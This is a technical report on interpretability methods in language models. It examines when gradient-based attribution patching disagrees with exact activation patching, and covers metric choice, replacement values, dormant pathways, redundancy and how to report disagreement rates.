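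The errors were small even without Guided-AP. On Gemma, Guided-AP lowered the total error from 1.4–1.8% of the summed effects to 0.7–1.2%. (The 60.8% error that Zhang and Wang found for factual recall in the same model concerns the five most important attention heads, with different prompts and another metric.) Whether the improvement matters depends on the accuracy a researcher needs. To reach an average error of 1% on indirect object identification, the baseline needed 2,416 patches per layer and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, 32 patches were enough and the baseline was faster. Guided-AP missed the 1% target on factual completion.

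The constant shift also didn't help identify the most important neurons, since both methods already found nearly all of the top ten. It leaves the signed order of the unmeasured estimates unchanged, so it is better suited to estimating sizes than to ranking.

### Why errors on one prompt share a sign

In 43% to 51% of the Gemma cases, depending on the task, at least three quarters of the neurons' errors had the same sign. That would almost never happen if thousands of signs were independent, but in the other cases, roughly half, fewer errors shared a sign.

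Saturation at each component doesn't readily explain why errors would share a sign. When saturation makes a gradient estimate miss an effect, the error E has the same sign as the effect, so a layer with some neurons that raise the metric and others that lower it would have errors of both signs. A shared sign suggests a cause that acts on all the neurons alike.

Normalisation is one possible cause of recurring errors. Suppose the metric is computed from the residual stream after the stream is divided by its length, and patching a neuron adds a vector orthogonal to both the stream and the direction that determines the metric. The gradient estimate of the patch's effect is zero. But the patch makes the stream longer, which multiplies the metric by 1/√(1 + r²), where r is the length of the added vector relative to that of the stream. For r = 0.1, the metric shrinks by about 0.5%. If the metric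 is positive, patching any such neuron lowers it while the gradient predicts no change, so these errors all have the same sign.

Rounding may also cause shared errors, even without any non-linearity in the function the network is meant to compute. Every effect on a prompt is measured as a difference from the same clean run, so if rounding makes the clean output too high by 0.00001, every measured effect is too low by 0.00001. This will appear in a pilot as a shared error. The 64-bit column suggests that rounding contributed to some extent, since the reduction shrank in every setting and more than halved for factual completion in Qwen3-32B.

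When Zhang and colleagues also used the more precise effects to learn the shift, the reductions recovered to between 9.5% and 25.4%. Rounding in the final step therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the earlier layers still ran in 32-bit precision, and rounding there would also affect every difference from the clean run. Running the whole model in 64-bit precision on a few prompts would separate the effects of rounding from those of normalisation.

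### Learning a component's error from other prompts

Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component across prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration groups of prompts. They then added each measured head's mean error to its average gradient estimate on 100 new groups. They left the averages for unmeasured heads unchanged.

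The table also includes a version that uses curvature probes (explained below) instead of the exact measurements. Negative numbers mean that the correction lowered the error of the average effects.

| Model | Task | Heads measured (%) | Change in error, exact measurements (%) | Change in error, curvature probes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Indirect object | 10.5 | +5 | −33 |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual | 12.6 | −75 | −46 |
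| Qwen3-8B | Subject-verb agreement | 23.0 | −19 | −12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Indirect object | 20.8 | +52 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Factual | 18.0 | −79 | −46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Subject-verb agreement | 27.7 | −25 | +1 |

Factual completion gives the best evidence that errors are concentrated in a small share of heads and recur across prompts. In Qwen3-8B, correcting 12.6% of the heads removed 75% of the error, so those heads must have accounted for at least 75% of it. Their errors must also have been similar on new prompts, or the correction would have failed. The gains on subject-verb agreement were too uncertain to establish an improvement.

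In the average effects, 90% to 98% of the total absolute error also had the same sign, since the absolute value of the mean signed error was 81% to 96% of the mean absolute error. This measure gives more weight to heads with larger errors, so a few such heads could produce these percentages even if the errors of the other heads had mixed signs.

On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised the error by 52%, which Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with selection bias. They had measured the heads with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt, so a head entered the sample only on prompts where its estimate was large. Suppose a head's true effect is 1 on all ten prompts, and its estimate is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other nine. The average estimate is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. If the researcher measures the head only where the estimate is 3, the learned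 correction is −2. Applying it to all ten prompts lowers the average to −0.8 and increases the error from 0.2 to 1.8.

A correction to an average helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice its size. Finding that errors recur within the calibration data doesn't guarantee either condition. When Zhang and colleagues split that data in half, the heads' errors in the two halves correlated at 0.69 for indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, higher than for subject-verb agreement in either model. But the heads in both halves were selected by the size of their estimates, so the same bias could recur in both.

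Choosing which heads to patch on a new prompt requires the expected size of each head's error, regardless of sign, rather than its average error. If a head's error alternates between +1 and −1, its average correction is zero, but patching it removes an error of 1 every time. With 16 patches per prompt, choosing heads with a learned model of error size gave 12% lower error than choosing those with the largest estimates on indirect object identification in Qwen3-8B, at the same projected total compute over 10,000 prompts. On factual completion, the learned model did 18% to 20% worse in both models because the heads with the largest estimates already had the largest errors.

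Learning corrections is also worth the compute only over many prompts. Where it improved the averages, the projected break-even point was between about 500 and 2,700 prompts. For 100 prompts, using the compute for exact patches was better in every setting. Zhang and Wang used between 35 and 280 prompts per task in their main comparison, so many analyses of this kind would have too few prompts to benefit.

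### Curvature probes as a calibration signal

A curvature probe is the joint Hessian-vector product with random signs described earlier, and the correction for each head is half its average probe value. The probes give every head a value on every calibration prompt, which avoids selection by estimate size. This may be why the probes did better than exact measurements on indirect object identification in both models.

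On factual completion, probes removed 46% of the error, compared with 75% to 79% for exact measurements. Like other second-order estimates, probes miss changes further along the path, and interactions between heads make them noisy. For the median head in Qwen3-8B on indirect object identification, a single probe's noise was 77 times the head's own curvature. Averaging eight probes on each of 50 prompts divides the noise by about 20, to nearly four times the curvature. The correction can still work if the heads that account for most of the error have much stronger curvature than the median head.

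The two halves of the probe data had correlations of 0.95 to 0.97, but strong interactions produce large noise in both halves, so some of this agreement may reflect the size of the noise. One product took about as long as 15 exact patches in the researchers' implementation. Probes are therefore most useful when a researcher needs some information about every component. Exact patches are faster and more accurate for finding the actual error of a few components.

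### Samples chosen by size

The shifts and the averages failed for the same reason. The components with the largest estimates differ systematically from other components, and the prompts on which a component's estimate is large differ systematically from other prompts. Patching these cases is a good way to verify important effects, but their errors are a poor guide to the errors in other cases.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) compared estimated and exact effects for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads and had a correlation of 0.983, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Small errors can reorder the many heads with tiny effects, so the lower rank correlation doesn't imply large errors. Still, the close agreement on the top heads didn't extend to the rest of the ranking.

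Statisticians have a general method for combining easily computed predictions with a few exact measurements. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) estimates the average prediction error from a labelled sample and uses it to correct a result based on predictions for the whole population. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) extends this to samples that include uncertain cases more often, and weights the cases to correct for their unequal chances of selection.

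For example, a researcher with 1,000 components could patch the 100 with the largest estimates and each of the other 900 with a probability of 10%, for an expected total of 190 patches. Without weights, the largest 100 would make up more than half the sample but are only a tenth of the population. Counting each randomly chosen component ten times corrects this on average. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses the same inverse-probability weights to remove selection bias. Weighting can't correct a sample that contains only the largest estimates, because the other components had no chance of being chosen.

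The weights remove bias but can make the result noisy if the score used to choose the sample predicts the errors poorly. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) therefore interpolates between targeted and uniform sampling, depending on how good the score is. Relying on estimate size alone as the score is risky here because false negatives have small estimates by definition.

### What a recurring error identifies

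If a component's error has the same sign and a similar size on many prompts, the simplest explanation is a stable non-linearity. The component starts from a similar part of the curve each time, and the patch moves it a similar distance. An attention head that always attends strongly to one position would behave this way. But cancellation between routes or a mistake in the code, such as taking the gradient from the wrong run, could also cause a recurring error. The error alone doesn't show whether the curve has a plateau or a sharp bend, or which later layer causes it. Partial replacements on a few prompts would show the curve's shape, but not the layer.

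Whether an error recurs may also depend on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues learned and tested each correction on the same task, and prompts within a task often share a structure, so the results don't show that a head's error is a fixed property of the head.

Some evidence from other groups suggests that errors are tied to particular places in a network. *RelP* (2025) confirms Nanda's finding that estimates are poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream of GPT-2 small. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that estimates for learned features were generally accurate but sometimes fell short of the true effects, most notably in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients improved those estimates significantly, which points to a changing slope. The location of the errors varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*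 (2026) reports that estimates for the robot-control model π0.5 fell increasingly short in later layers.

None of these studies tests whether errors measured on some components or prompts can correct the estimates for others. No independent replication of Guided-AP seems to have appeared, and two of its three authors, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang, also wrote the paper on the reliability score. A useful replication would repeat the indirect object identification test in Qwen2.5-7B with randomly chosen calibration heads. If selection bias caused the 52% increase in error, the increase should then disappear.

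## Disagreement that comes from the metric or the intervention

Before comparing gradients with interventions, a researcher chooses a metric to read from the output and a value to put in the component's place. Both choices affect the disagreement E. When E isn't zero, the change in slope may come from the metric's formula or from values that no real prompt produces. E can also be zero for a component that matters.

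### One internal change under four metrics

When only two answers are possible, a language model gives the correct one a probability of σ(d), where d is the logit difference and σ is the sigmoid. Suppose an intervention changes d by 6 and everything between the component and the logits is linear, so the gradient predicts the change in d exactly. The table shows this change measured in four ways.

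| Metric | Estimate, d from 3 to −3 | Effect | Estimate, d from −3 to 3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −6 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability | −0.27 | −0.91 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Log-probability | −0.28 | −3.00 | 5.72 | 3.00 |
| KL divergence from the unpatched run | 0 | 2.72 | 0 | 2.72 |

The logit difference is linear in the final logits, so it adds no disagreement of its own. When the metric is probability, the gradient estimate is 30% of the intervention's effect, although the network and the intervention are the same. Probability grows almost exponentially with the logit while the answer is unlikely and levels off near 1, so it is flat at both ends. Log-probability is nearly linear in the logit while the answer is unlikely, but it saturates once the model is confident in the answer. With this metric, the gradient estimate is about a tenth of the effect if the model starts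 out confidently right and almost twice the effect if it starts out confidently wrong.

Nanda recommends the logit difference for tasks with two answers and warns against using probability as the metric. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.0001 on the corrupted prompt and 0.9 on the clean one. A patch that recovers half the gap in log-probability raises the probability to only 0.0095, closing about 1% of the gap in probability. Nanda suspects that this effect is why ROME, a well-known study of factual recall, had to patch ten layers at a time.

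The intervention itself provides enough information to separate the metric's share of E from the network's. Let z be the final logits and let the metric be M = f(z). Let Δz be the measured change in the logits and Δ̂z its gradient estimate. Then

E = [f(z + Δz) − f(z) − ∇f(z) · Δz] + ∇f(z) · (Δz − Δ̂z).

The bracket is the metric's share of E, and you can compute it from just the logits of the patched and unpatched runs. The rest of E is the network's share. In the probability row, where d goes from 3 to −3, the metric's share is −0.63 and the network's is zero.

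A saturated metric can also make real disagreement look small. At d = 3 the slope of the probability is 0.045, so an error of 2 in the estimated logit difference contributes only 0.09 to E. The same slope multiplies every component's estimate, so it doesn't change their order on a single prompt. But it gives little weight in an average over prompts to those on which the model is confident. An estimate at d = 0 counts 5.5 times as much as an equally large one at d = 3.

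KL divergence is the extreme case. Syed and colleagues point out that it is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Every gradient estimate is then zero, even in a linear network, and E equals the whole effect. A disagreement rate computed this way would measure only how many components have an effect above the tolerance. Syed and colleagues used task-specific metrics to avoid the zero gradients.

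The problem arises only when the gradient comes from the reference run. If the researcher patches clean activations into a corrupted run and measures divergence from the clean output, the gradient at the corrupted run isn't zero. In the example, the gradient estimate for moving d from −3 to 3 is then −5.43, while the actual effect is −2.72.

Even the logit difference d can make damage look like recovery, and neither gradients nor interventions reveal this. When the two prompts of a pair are mirror images, d goes from −x on the corrupted prompt to x on the clean one. Nanda notes that setting all the logits to zero would bring d to 0, which looks like recovering half of the model's performance. Checking each answer's logit separately distinguishes the two.

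### One gradient, three replacement values

The gradient at the original value doesn't depend on the replacement, but δ and the intervention effect do. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, the paper that introduced GIM, gives an example using an attention match score, which is a query multiplied by a key. If the query is 4X and the key is 5X for the same input X, the score is 20X². At X = 3, the score is 180 and its gradient is 120. The paper replaces X with zero. The other two replacements in the table are invented.

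| Replacement for X = 3 | Estimate | Effect | Estimate with GIM's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −360 | −180 | −180 |
| Mean over many prompts, here 2 | −120 | −100 | −60 |
| Value on another prompt, here −3 | −720 | 0 | −360 |

A researcher could conclude from this one point that the gradient is off by a factor of two, that it is about right, or that it predicts a huge effect where there is none. GIM's correction halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. This correction is exact when the replacement is zero, but when the replacement is the mean, it turns a 20% overestimate into a 40% underestimate.

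With vectors, the choice of replacement also affects the length of δ. Suppose a head's output consists of a part of length 10 that is the same on every prompt and a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the prompt. Replacing the output with its mean removes only the second part, so δ has length 1. Replacing it with the output from an unrelated prompt gives a length of about 1.4, and replacing it with zero gives about 10. If the curvature is similar in all directions, the second-order part of E is about 100 times larger with zero than with the mean, because it grows with the square of the length.

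The three replacements also measure different effects. Replacing a component's activation with one from a matched prompt changes only one detail. Replacing it with zero removes all the information the component carries, including, as Nanda notes, the information that a name should come next. Estimates for all three replacements can use the same backward pass, so comparing the estimates takes little extra compute, though running the interventions takes more.

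### Replacing a whole residual stream

In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small, the estimates were worst for whole residual streams and the first MLP layer. Nanda shows this in scatter plots without giving correlations, and adds that the residual stream estimates still roughly indicated where the information was.

Nanda's team expected nearly perfect estimates near the last layer, because little except normalisation and the conversion to logits comes after that point, and was surprised when the estimates failed there. Normalisation divides the residual stream by its length, so the gradient is zero along the stream's direction. This matters little for a small patch, which in a space with hundreds of dimensions is usually almost perpendicular to the stream. Replacing the whole stream, however, usually changes it along its own direction too. Nanda suggests a different cause for the failure at the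 first MLP layer. That layer seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and tokens are discrete, so values between two tokens may not be meaningful inputs to the model.

Errors were also larger for larger components in later measurements. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's median error was about eleven times as large for whole residual streams as for head outputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz found much smaller errors for the final state, but this doesn't contradict Nanda's observation, because they used midpoint gradients or averaged over both directions of replacement. Either choice removes the largest term in the error of a gradient taken at the starting point.

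A large E for a whole stream is therefore weak evidence of a problem in any particular layer, because almost any replacement of that size will cross a bend somewhere.

### Interventions that activate a dormant pathway

So far this report has judged the gradient against the intervention. An intervention measures exactly what the altered network does, but the altered network may work in a way the original never does. A patched run combines one component's activation from one prompt with the rest of the computation from another, and that combination may not occur on any real text.

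Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, found a clear case of this. They studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction v of length one. If h is the activation on the prompt being altered and h′ is the activation on the other prompt, the patched activation is

h + [(h′ − h) · v] v.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output equals the second. The activation is (0, 0) on the prompt being patched and (2, 0) on the other prompt. The first number differs between the prompts but is disconnected from the output. The second affects the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on both prompts. Patching along the direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the activation to (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Replacing the whole activation gives (2, 0), and the output stays at 0.

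The network in this example is linear, so the gradient estimate of the diagonal patch is also 1 and E is zero. Under both methods, the component appears to pass on the difference between the prompts, but it doesn't do so in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues produced the illusion in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, using prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. They used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction so that patching along it changes the answer, once in an MLP layer and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one after patching.

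| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Only the part of it that later heads read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

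Most of the effect in the MLP layer disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, so a strong effect doesn't show that the layer learned anything relevant. They saw the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching along a direction often changed which fact the model recalled, but patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

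Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever an unused MLP layer sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They argue for this informally and don't measure how common it is. They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more than the final output, rather than rejecting subspace patching. The danger is greatest when an optimiser has chosen the direction. Patching a whole head or neuron at least inserts a value that the component actually produced on some prompt.

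### Two zeros and a large joint effect

The gradient and the intervention effect can also both be zero for a component that matters. Take min(1, x + y) at x = 1 and y = 1. The sum is 2, so the function is on its plateau and both gradients are zero. Setting x to 0 reduces the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so the intervention effect is zero too, and the same holds for y. Setting both to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

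Hao's string "aacb" had the same structure, since either *a* could complete the pair. This structure is a soft version of a logical OR. The corresponding AND, max(0, x + y − 1), fails in the opposite direction.

| Function | Change in each input | Estimate for x | Effect of x alone | Effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x + y) | 1 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| min(1, x + y) | 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
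| max(0, x + y − 1) | 1 → 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| max(0, x + y − 1) | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient and the intervention agree in every row, so E is always zero for a single input. Integrated gradients, computed along the path where both inputs move together, gives each input of min(1, x + y) a score of magnitude ½. This shows the dependence that both single-input scores do not detect.

Redundancy can also produce disagreement. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when an earlier head stops working. Patching the earlier head may then have little effect, but the backup heads compensate in a strongly non-linear way, so the earlier head is still likely to get a high gradient attribution. Nanda counts this as an advantage of the gradient because the head does matter in normal operation, so the disagreement here points to a limitation of the intervention.

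### Redundant positions in the attention softmax

The GIM paper found the OR pattern inside attention. In its illustration, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing the match score for either of the first two positions moves the attention to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1 unless both scores are removed.

The paper also proves that the gradient vanishes in this situation. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on position j and gⱼ the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The slope with respect to the match score at j is

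sⱼ × Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k.

If all the positions with noticeable weight have the same g, their terms cancel and only positions with tiny weights contribute. The output then doesn't respond strongly to a position's score, even at a weight of 0.5, where the weight itself does. This differs from the saturation that Kramár and colleagues studied, where a single weight is close to 0 or 1.

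Match scores of 5, 5 and 0 give weights close to those in the illustration. The table sets one or both of the high scores to 0.

| Change | Gradient estimate | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First score from 5 to 0 | −0.0084 | −0.0033 |
| Both high scores from 5 to 0 | −0.017 | −0.330 |

The two positions together hold 99.7% of the attention, so as a pair they are saturated. Patching one key changes only one of their scores, and both methods correctly find almost no effect. Patching the query can change both scores at once, and the gradient then underestimates the effect by a factor of about 20. Whether this redundancy appears as a disagreement therefore depends on which component the researcher patches.

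To find real cases, the researchers took the attention weights whose product with their slope was in the top 1%. They kept those where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the slopes at these positions had a standard deviation below 10% of their mean. In the cases selected from Llama-3.2-1B on a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect of the two largest scores consistently exceeded the sum of their separate effects, and plain gradients underestimated the joint effect.

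This confirms that the effect persists through the later layers. But the researchers selected cases with nearly equal slopes, the condition under which the proof predicts a small gradient. The number of cases, 65 to 1,200 per input, also depends on thresholds they chose only to get a set they could plot, so it doesn't measure what share of important attention scores is redundant.

To correct this, GIM recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 in the backward pass, which evens out the weights. In the example with scores of 5, 5 and 0, the formula above then gives an attribution of −0.095 for each high score. The sum, −0.19, is much closer to the joint effect of −0.33, but each attribution is now 29 times the effect of removing that position alone. GIM can therefore work well for joint effects and still do badly on single heads.

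GIM's benchmark results are weak evidence for its softmax change. GIM also holds the normalisation fixed and halves the gradient at products, and the researchers tested the method without each change. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls as the highest-scoring tokens are removed. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, it was 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the softmax change, 0.55 without the fixed normalisation and 0.36 without the halving. Leaving out the softmax change raised average sufficiency, a second measure where lower is better, from 0.29 to 0.32.

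### The narrower claim

In all of these cases, the comparison is still a valid test of whether the gradient predicts this intervention's effect on this metric. For min(1, x + y) at (1, 1), the gradient correctly predicts that changing x alone has no effect. For the diagonal patch, it predicts the new output exactly. But these results don't show that x is unimportant, or that the patched component normally carries the information.

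The GIM paper similarly holds that a method should estimate the joint effect if a perturbation would change several interacting scores, and the individual effect otherwise. Tracing which scores an early change reaches becomes harder with depth, so the paper assumes that a perturbation always affects all the interacting scores, an assumption it calls naive.

### Controls that separate the causes

Four controls help to find out why E is large, or whether an E near zero hides something.

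- **Change the metric.** Repeat the comparison with the logit difference, or compute the metric's share of E from the stored logits. If the disagreement disappears, the metric caused it. This needs no new interventions if the researcher saved the logits, so it is the best place to start.
- **Shrink the replacement.** On a gently curved path, halving δ divides E by about four. In the example with 20X², E is 20 for a move from 3 to 2 and 5 for a move from 3 to 2.5. If E drops to zero instead, the first half of the path may be straight, with a kink or the edge of a plateau further along.
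- **Reverse the direction.** Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts exposes the redundancy in min(1, x + y), because both inputs then start at 0 and either has an effect of 1. An exact reversal that keeps y at 1 doesn't help, since the output stays at 1 whatever x does. Swapping the prompts hides an AND, so both directions are necessary.
- **Intervene on pairs.** Subtract the two single effects from the joint effect. The result is −1 when removing both inputs of min(1, x + y), +1 for the AND, and 0 if the components act independently. A shortlist of 100 components has 4,950 pairs, so it makes sense to start with those that seem to do the same job. Pairs can still miss larger groups. In min(1, x + y + z) with all three inputs at 1, removing any two changes nothing.

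If an optimiser chose the patched direction, the researcher should also patch the whole component and, separately, only the part of the direction that later layers can read. If the effect disappears in both tests, it probably comes from a dormant pathway.

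## Measuring and reporting a disagreement rate

To judge whether gradient estimates are reliable across a whole model, we need to know how often they disagree with interventions. Researchers have mostly measured this with a correlation. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi compared gradient estimates with interventions in two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instruction in several ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting the whole text, and patched the residual stream after the attention step of selected layers. Their metric was the training loss, which compares the predicted movement with a recorded demonstration.

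| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

In π0.5, the estimated effects of reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had the wrong sign. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect. Saturation could explain the small size of the estimates, but not their wrong sign.

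The values are also averaged over many samples, so the average effect and the average estimate can have opposite signs even when the estimate has the right sign on every sample. Suppose one sample has an effect of −1 and an estimate of −0.1, and another has an effect of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.2. The average effect is −0.25, but the average estimate is +0.05.

### What the two correlations support

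Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the reliability of attribution patching depends on the model and shouldn't be assumed to carry over between architectures. The difference between the two models is too large to be chance. The reported correlations and p-values imply about 98 data points for GR00T N1.7 and 63 for π0.5, which would fit seven kinds of altered instruction at each of 14 and 9 layers, respectively. Points from the same layer are probably related, but even if each layer counted as a single observation, the 95% intervals for the Pearson correlation wouldn't overlap: they would be 0.83 to 0.98 for GR00T N1.7 and −0.61 to 0.71 for π0.5.

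According to the paper, the estimates for GR00T N1.7 closely approximate the magnitude of the effects, but the correlations support a weaker claim because a correlation doesn't measure differences in scale. A high correlation can also come mainly from differences between layers, even if the estimates are poor within each one. The attribution results guided the choice of layers to verify, so these layers are not a random sample.

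The correlations also don't show where the errors are. According to one passage in the paper, the largest discrepancies for π0.5 are in the early layers. According to another, apart from reversed directions, the estimates track the effects reasonably well in early layers and fall increasingly short in later ones. An error rate for each group of layers would have shown which description is right.

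### Six measures on the same eight components

An invented example with two explanations shows how much the choice of measure matters. The "halved" explanation assigns every component half its true effect. The "patchy" explanation is exact for five components, but it misses the largest effect, reverses the sign of a moderate one and is slightly off for one that is almost zero.

| Component | Effect Δ | Halved estimate | Patchy estimate |
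|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 6 | −0.30 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

In the formulas below, N is the number of components, τ is the relative tolerance (here 25%), and f is a floor (here 0.1) that keeps tiny effects from producing huge relative errors. For component i, dᵢ is the difference between its rank by size of effect and its rank by size of estimate.

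| Measure | Formula | Halved | Patchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | share of components with \|Eᵢ\| > τ × max(\|Δᵢ\|, f) | 88% | 25% |
| Sign-disagreement rate | share with Δᵢ × Δ̂ᵢ < 0, among those with \|Δᵢ\| ≥ f | 0% | 14% |
| Relative summed error | Σ\|Eᵢ\| / Σ\|Δᵢ\| | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Top-3 overlap | share of the three largest effects that are among the three largest estimates | 1.00 | 0.67 |
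| Infidelity, one component at a time | ΣEᵢ² / N | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The patchy explanation is better on the disagreement rate and the relative summed error, and the halved one is better on the other four measures. The halved explanation is better for choosing components for exact patching, because it ranks them perfectly. The patchy one is better for estimating the size of a typical component's effect, despite its failure on component 1.

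Even within a single measure, the ranking of the two explanations can change with the tolerance. At a tolerance of 60%, the halved explanation's disagreement rate falls to zero, while the patchy one's stays at 25%. Plotting the rate against the tolerance avoids having to justify a single threshold.

With this denominator, the relative error of an estimate that has the right sign but is too small can't exceed 100%, while an overestimate's error has no limit. A tolerance of 100% would therefore never count an estimate of zero as a disagreement. Dividing by the larger of |Δ| and |Δ̂| instead, with the same floor, gives an estimate of half the effect the same relative error as an estimate of twice the effect.

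Choosing the floor is harder in a real layer, where most effects may be close to zero. If 950 of 1,000 neurons have negligible effects and negligible estimates, the disagreement rate can't exceed 5%, however bad the other estimates are. Reporting a second rate for only the components where Δ or Δ̂ is above the floor helps with this. These components include the false negatives, where only Δ is above the floor, and the false positives, where only Δ̂ is.

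Repeated measurements of the same intervention can disagree very little. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured every intervention three times on flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision whose connections follow the fly's mapped wiring. The same connections ranked in the top 20 and the top 40 each time, but he chose not to interpret the order of effects near zero.

### Measures that diverge in trained networks

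Dhawan's main comparison shows a similar conflict between measures. Flyvis has 604 classes of connection, few enough to intervene on each. Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with its average over separate calibration films, then compared the effects with two versions of the edge attribution patching score, one using the change to that average as δ and the other using the change to zero.

| Activation change in the estimate | AUC | Rank correlation |
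|---|---|---|
| To the average, as in the intervention | 0.970 | 0.872 |
| To zero | 0.933 | 0.126 |

The low rank correlation shows that the wrong δ destroyed most of the ordering, though a researcher who reported only the AUC would think the mismatch hardly mattered. Noise in the measured effects can't explain the low correlation, since the rank correlation between repeated measurements was at least 0.98. Nor is it evidence of non-linearity, because the two estimates assume different replacements.

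A change to a method can also improve one measure and worsen another. In one setting on indirect object identification in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues used curvature probes to choose which heads to patch exactly. Compared with patching the heads with the largest estimated effects, this lowered the mean absolute error by 11%, but it also lowered the share of the ten largest effects found from 99.2% to 97.0%.

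The same formula can give different disagreement rates depending on how researchers average over prompts. Suppose one prompt has a summed error of 1 and summed effects of 10, and another has a summed error of 0.5 and summed effects of 0.5. Averaging the two ratios gives 55%, while dividing total error by total effect gives 14%. Zhang and colleagues compute the ratio for each prompt and layer before averaging, which gives prompts with small effects as much weight as the others.

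### Infidelity and the choice of perturbation

The last measure in the invented example is a special case of a more general score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an explanation φ, which gives a score to each input feature, as

INFD = average of [I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

Here f is the network's output, x is the input, and I is a random perturbation drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual change.

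In patching notation, I is −δ and f is M. If φ is the gradient, the predicted change is −Δ̂ and the measured change is −Δ, so the bracketed term equals E. Infidelity is therefore the mean squared disagreement. If each perturbation I replaces one randomly chosen component, infidelity is ΣEᵢ²/N.

Infidelity squares the errors, which gives most of the weight to large ones. In the patchy explanation, component 1 accounts for 96% of the infidelity but only 83% of the summed absolute error. Infidelity also depends on the metric's units, since doubling the metric quadruples the infidelity. Dividing it by the mean squared effect removes the units and gives 0.25 for the halved explanation and 0.65 for the patchy one.

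Which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends largely on the distribution of I. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is the best explanation in the limit of tiny changes to single features, while occlusion is the best when each perturbation removes one whole feature. On the clipped ramp at x = 2, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 for small perturbations and 1 for a replacement with zero, so an infidelity value means little unless the perturbation is reported with it.

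Yeh and colleagues also argue that removing scattered pixels tells a researcher little, because the neighbouring pixels still carry most of the information, so they remove squares of pixels instead. The equivalent for patching would be to replace several components at once. This can expose redundancy, but it doesn't measure how often single-component estimates are wrong.

### How precise is a rate from 200 components?

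Measuring every component defeats the purpose of a gradient estimate, so a disagreement rate will usually come from a sample. Suppose a researcher draws 200 components at random, patches each one, and finds that 30 exceed the tolerance. The estimated rate p is 30/200, or 15%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

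where n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.15 and n = 200, it runs from 10.7% to 20.6%. Halving its width takes about 800 components.

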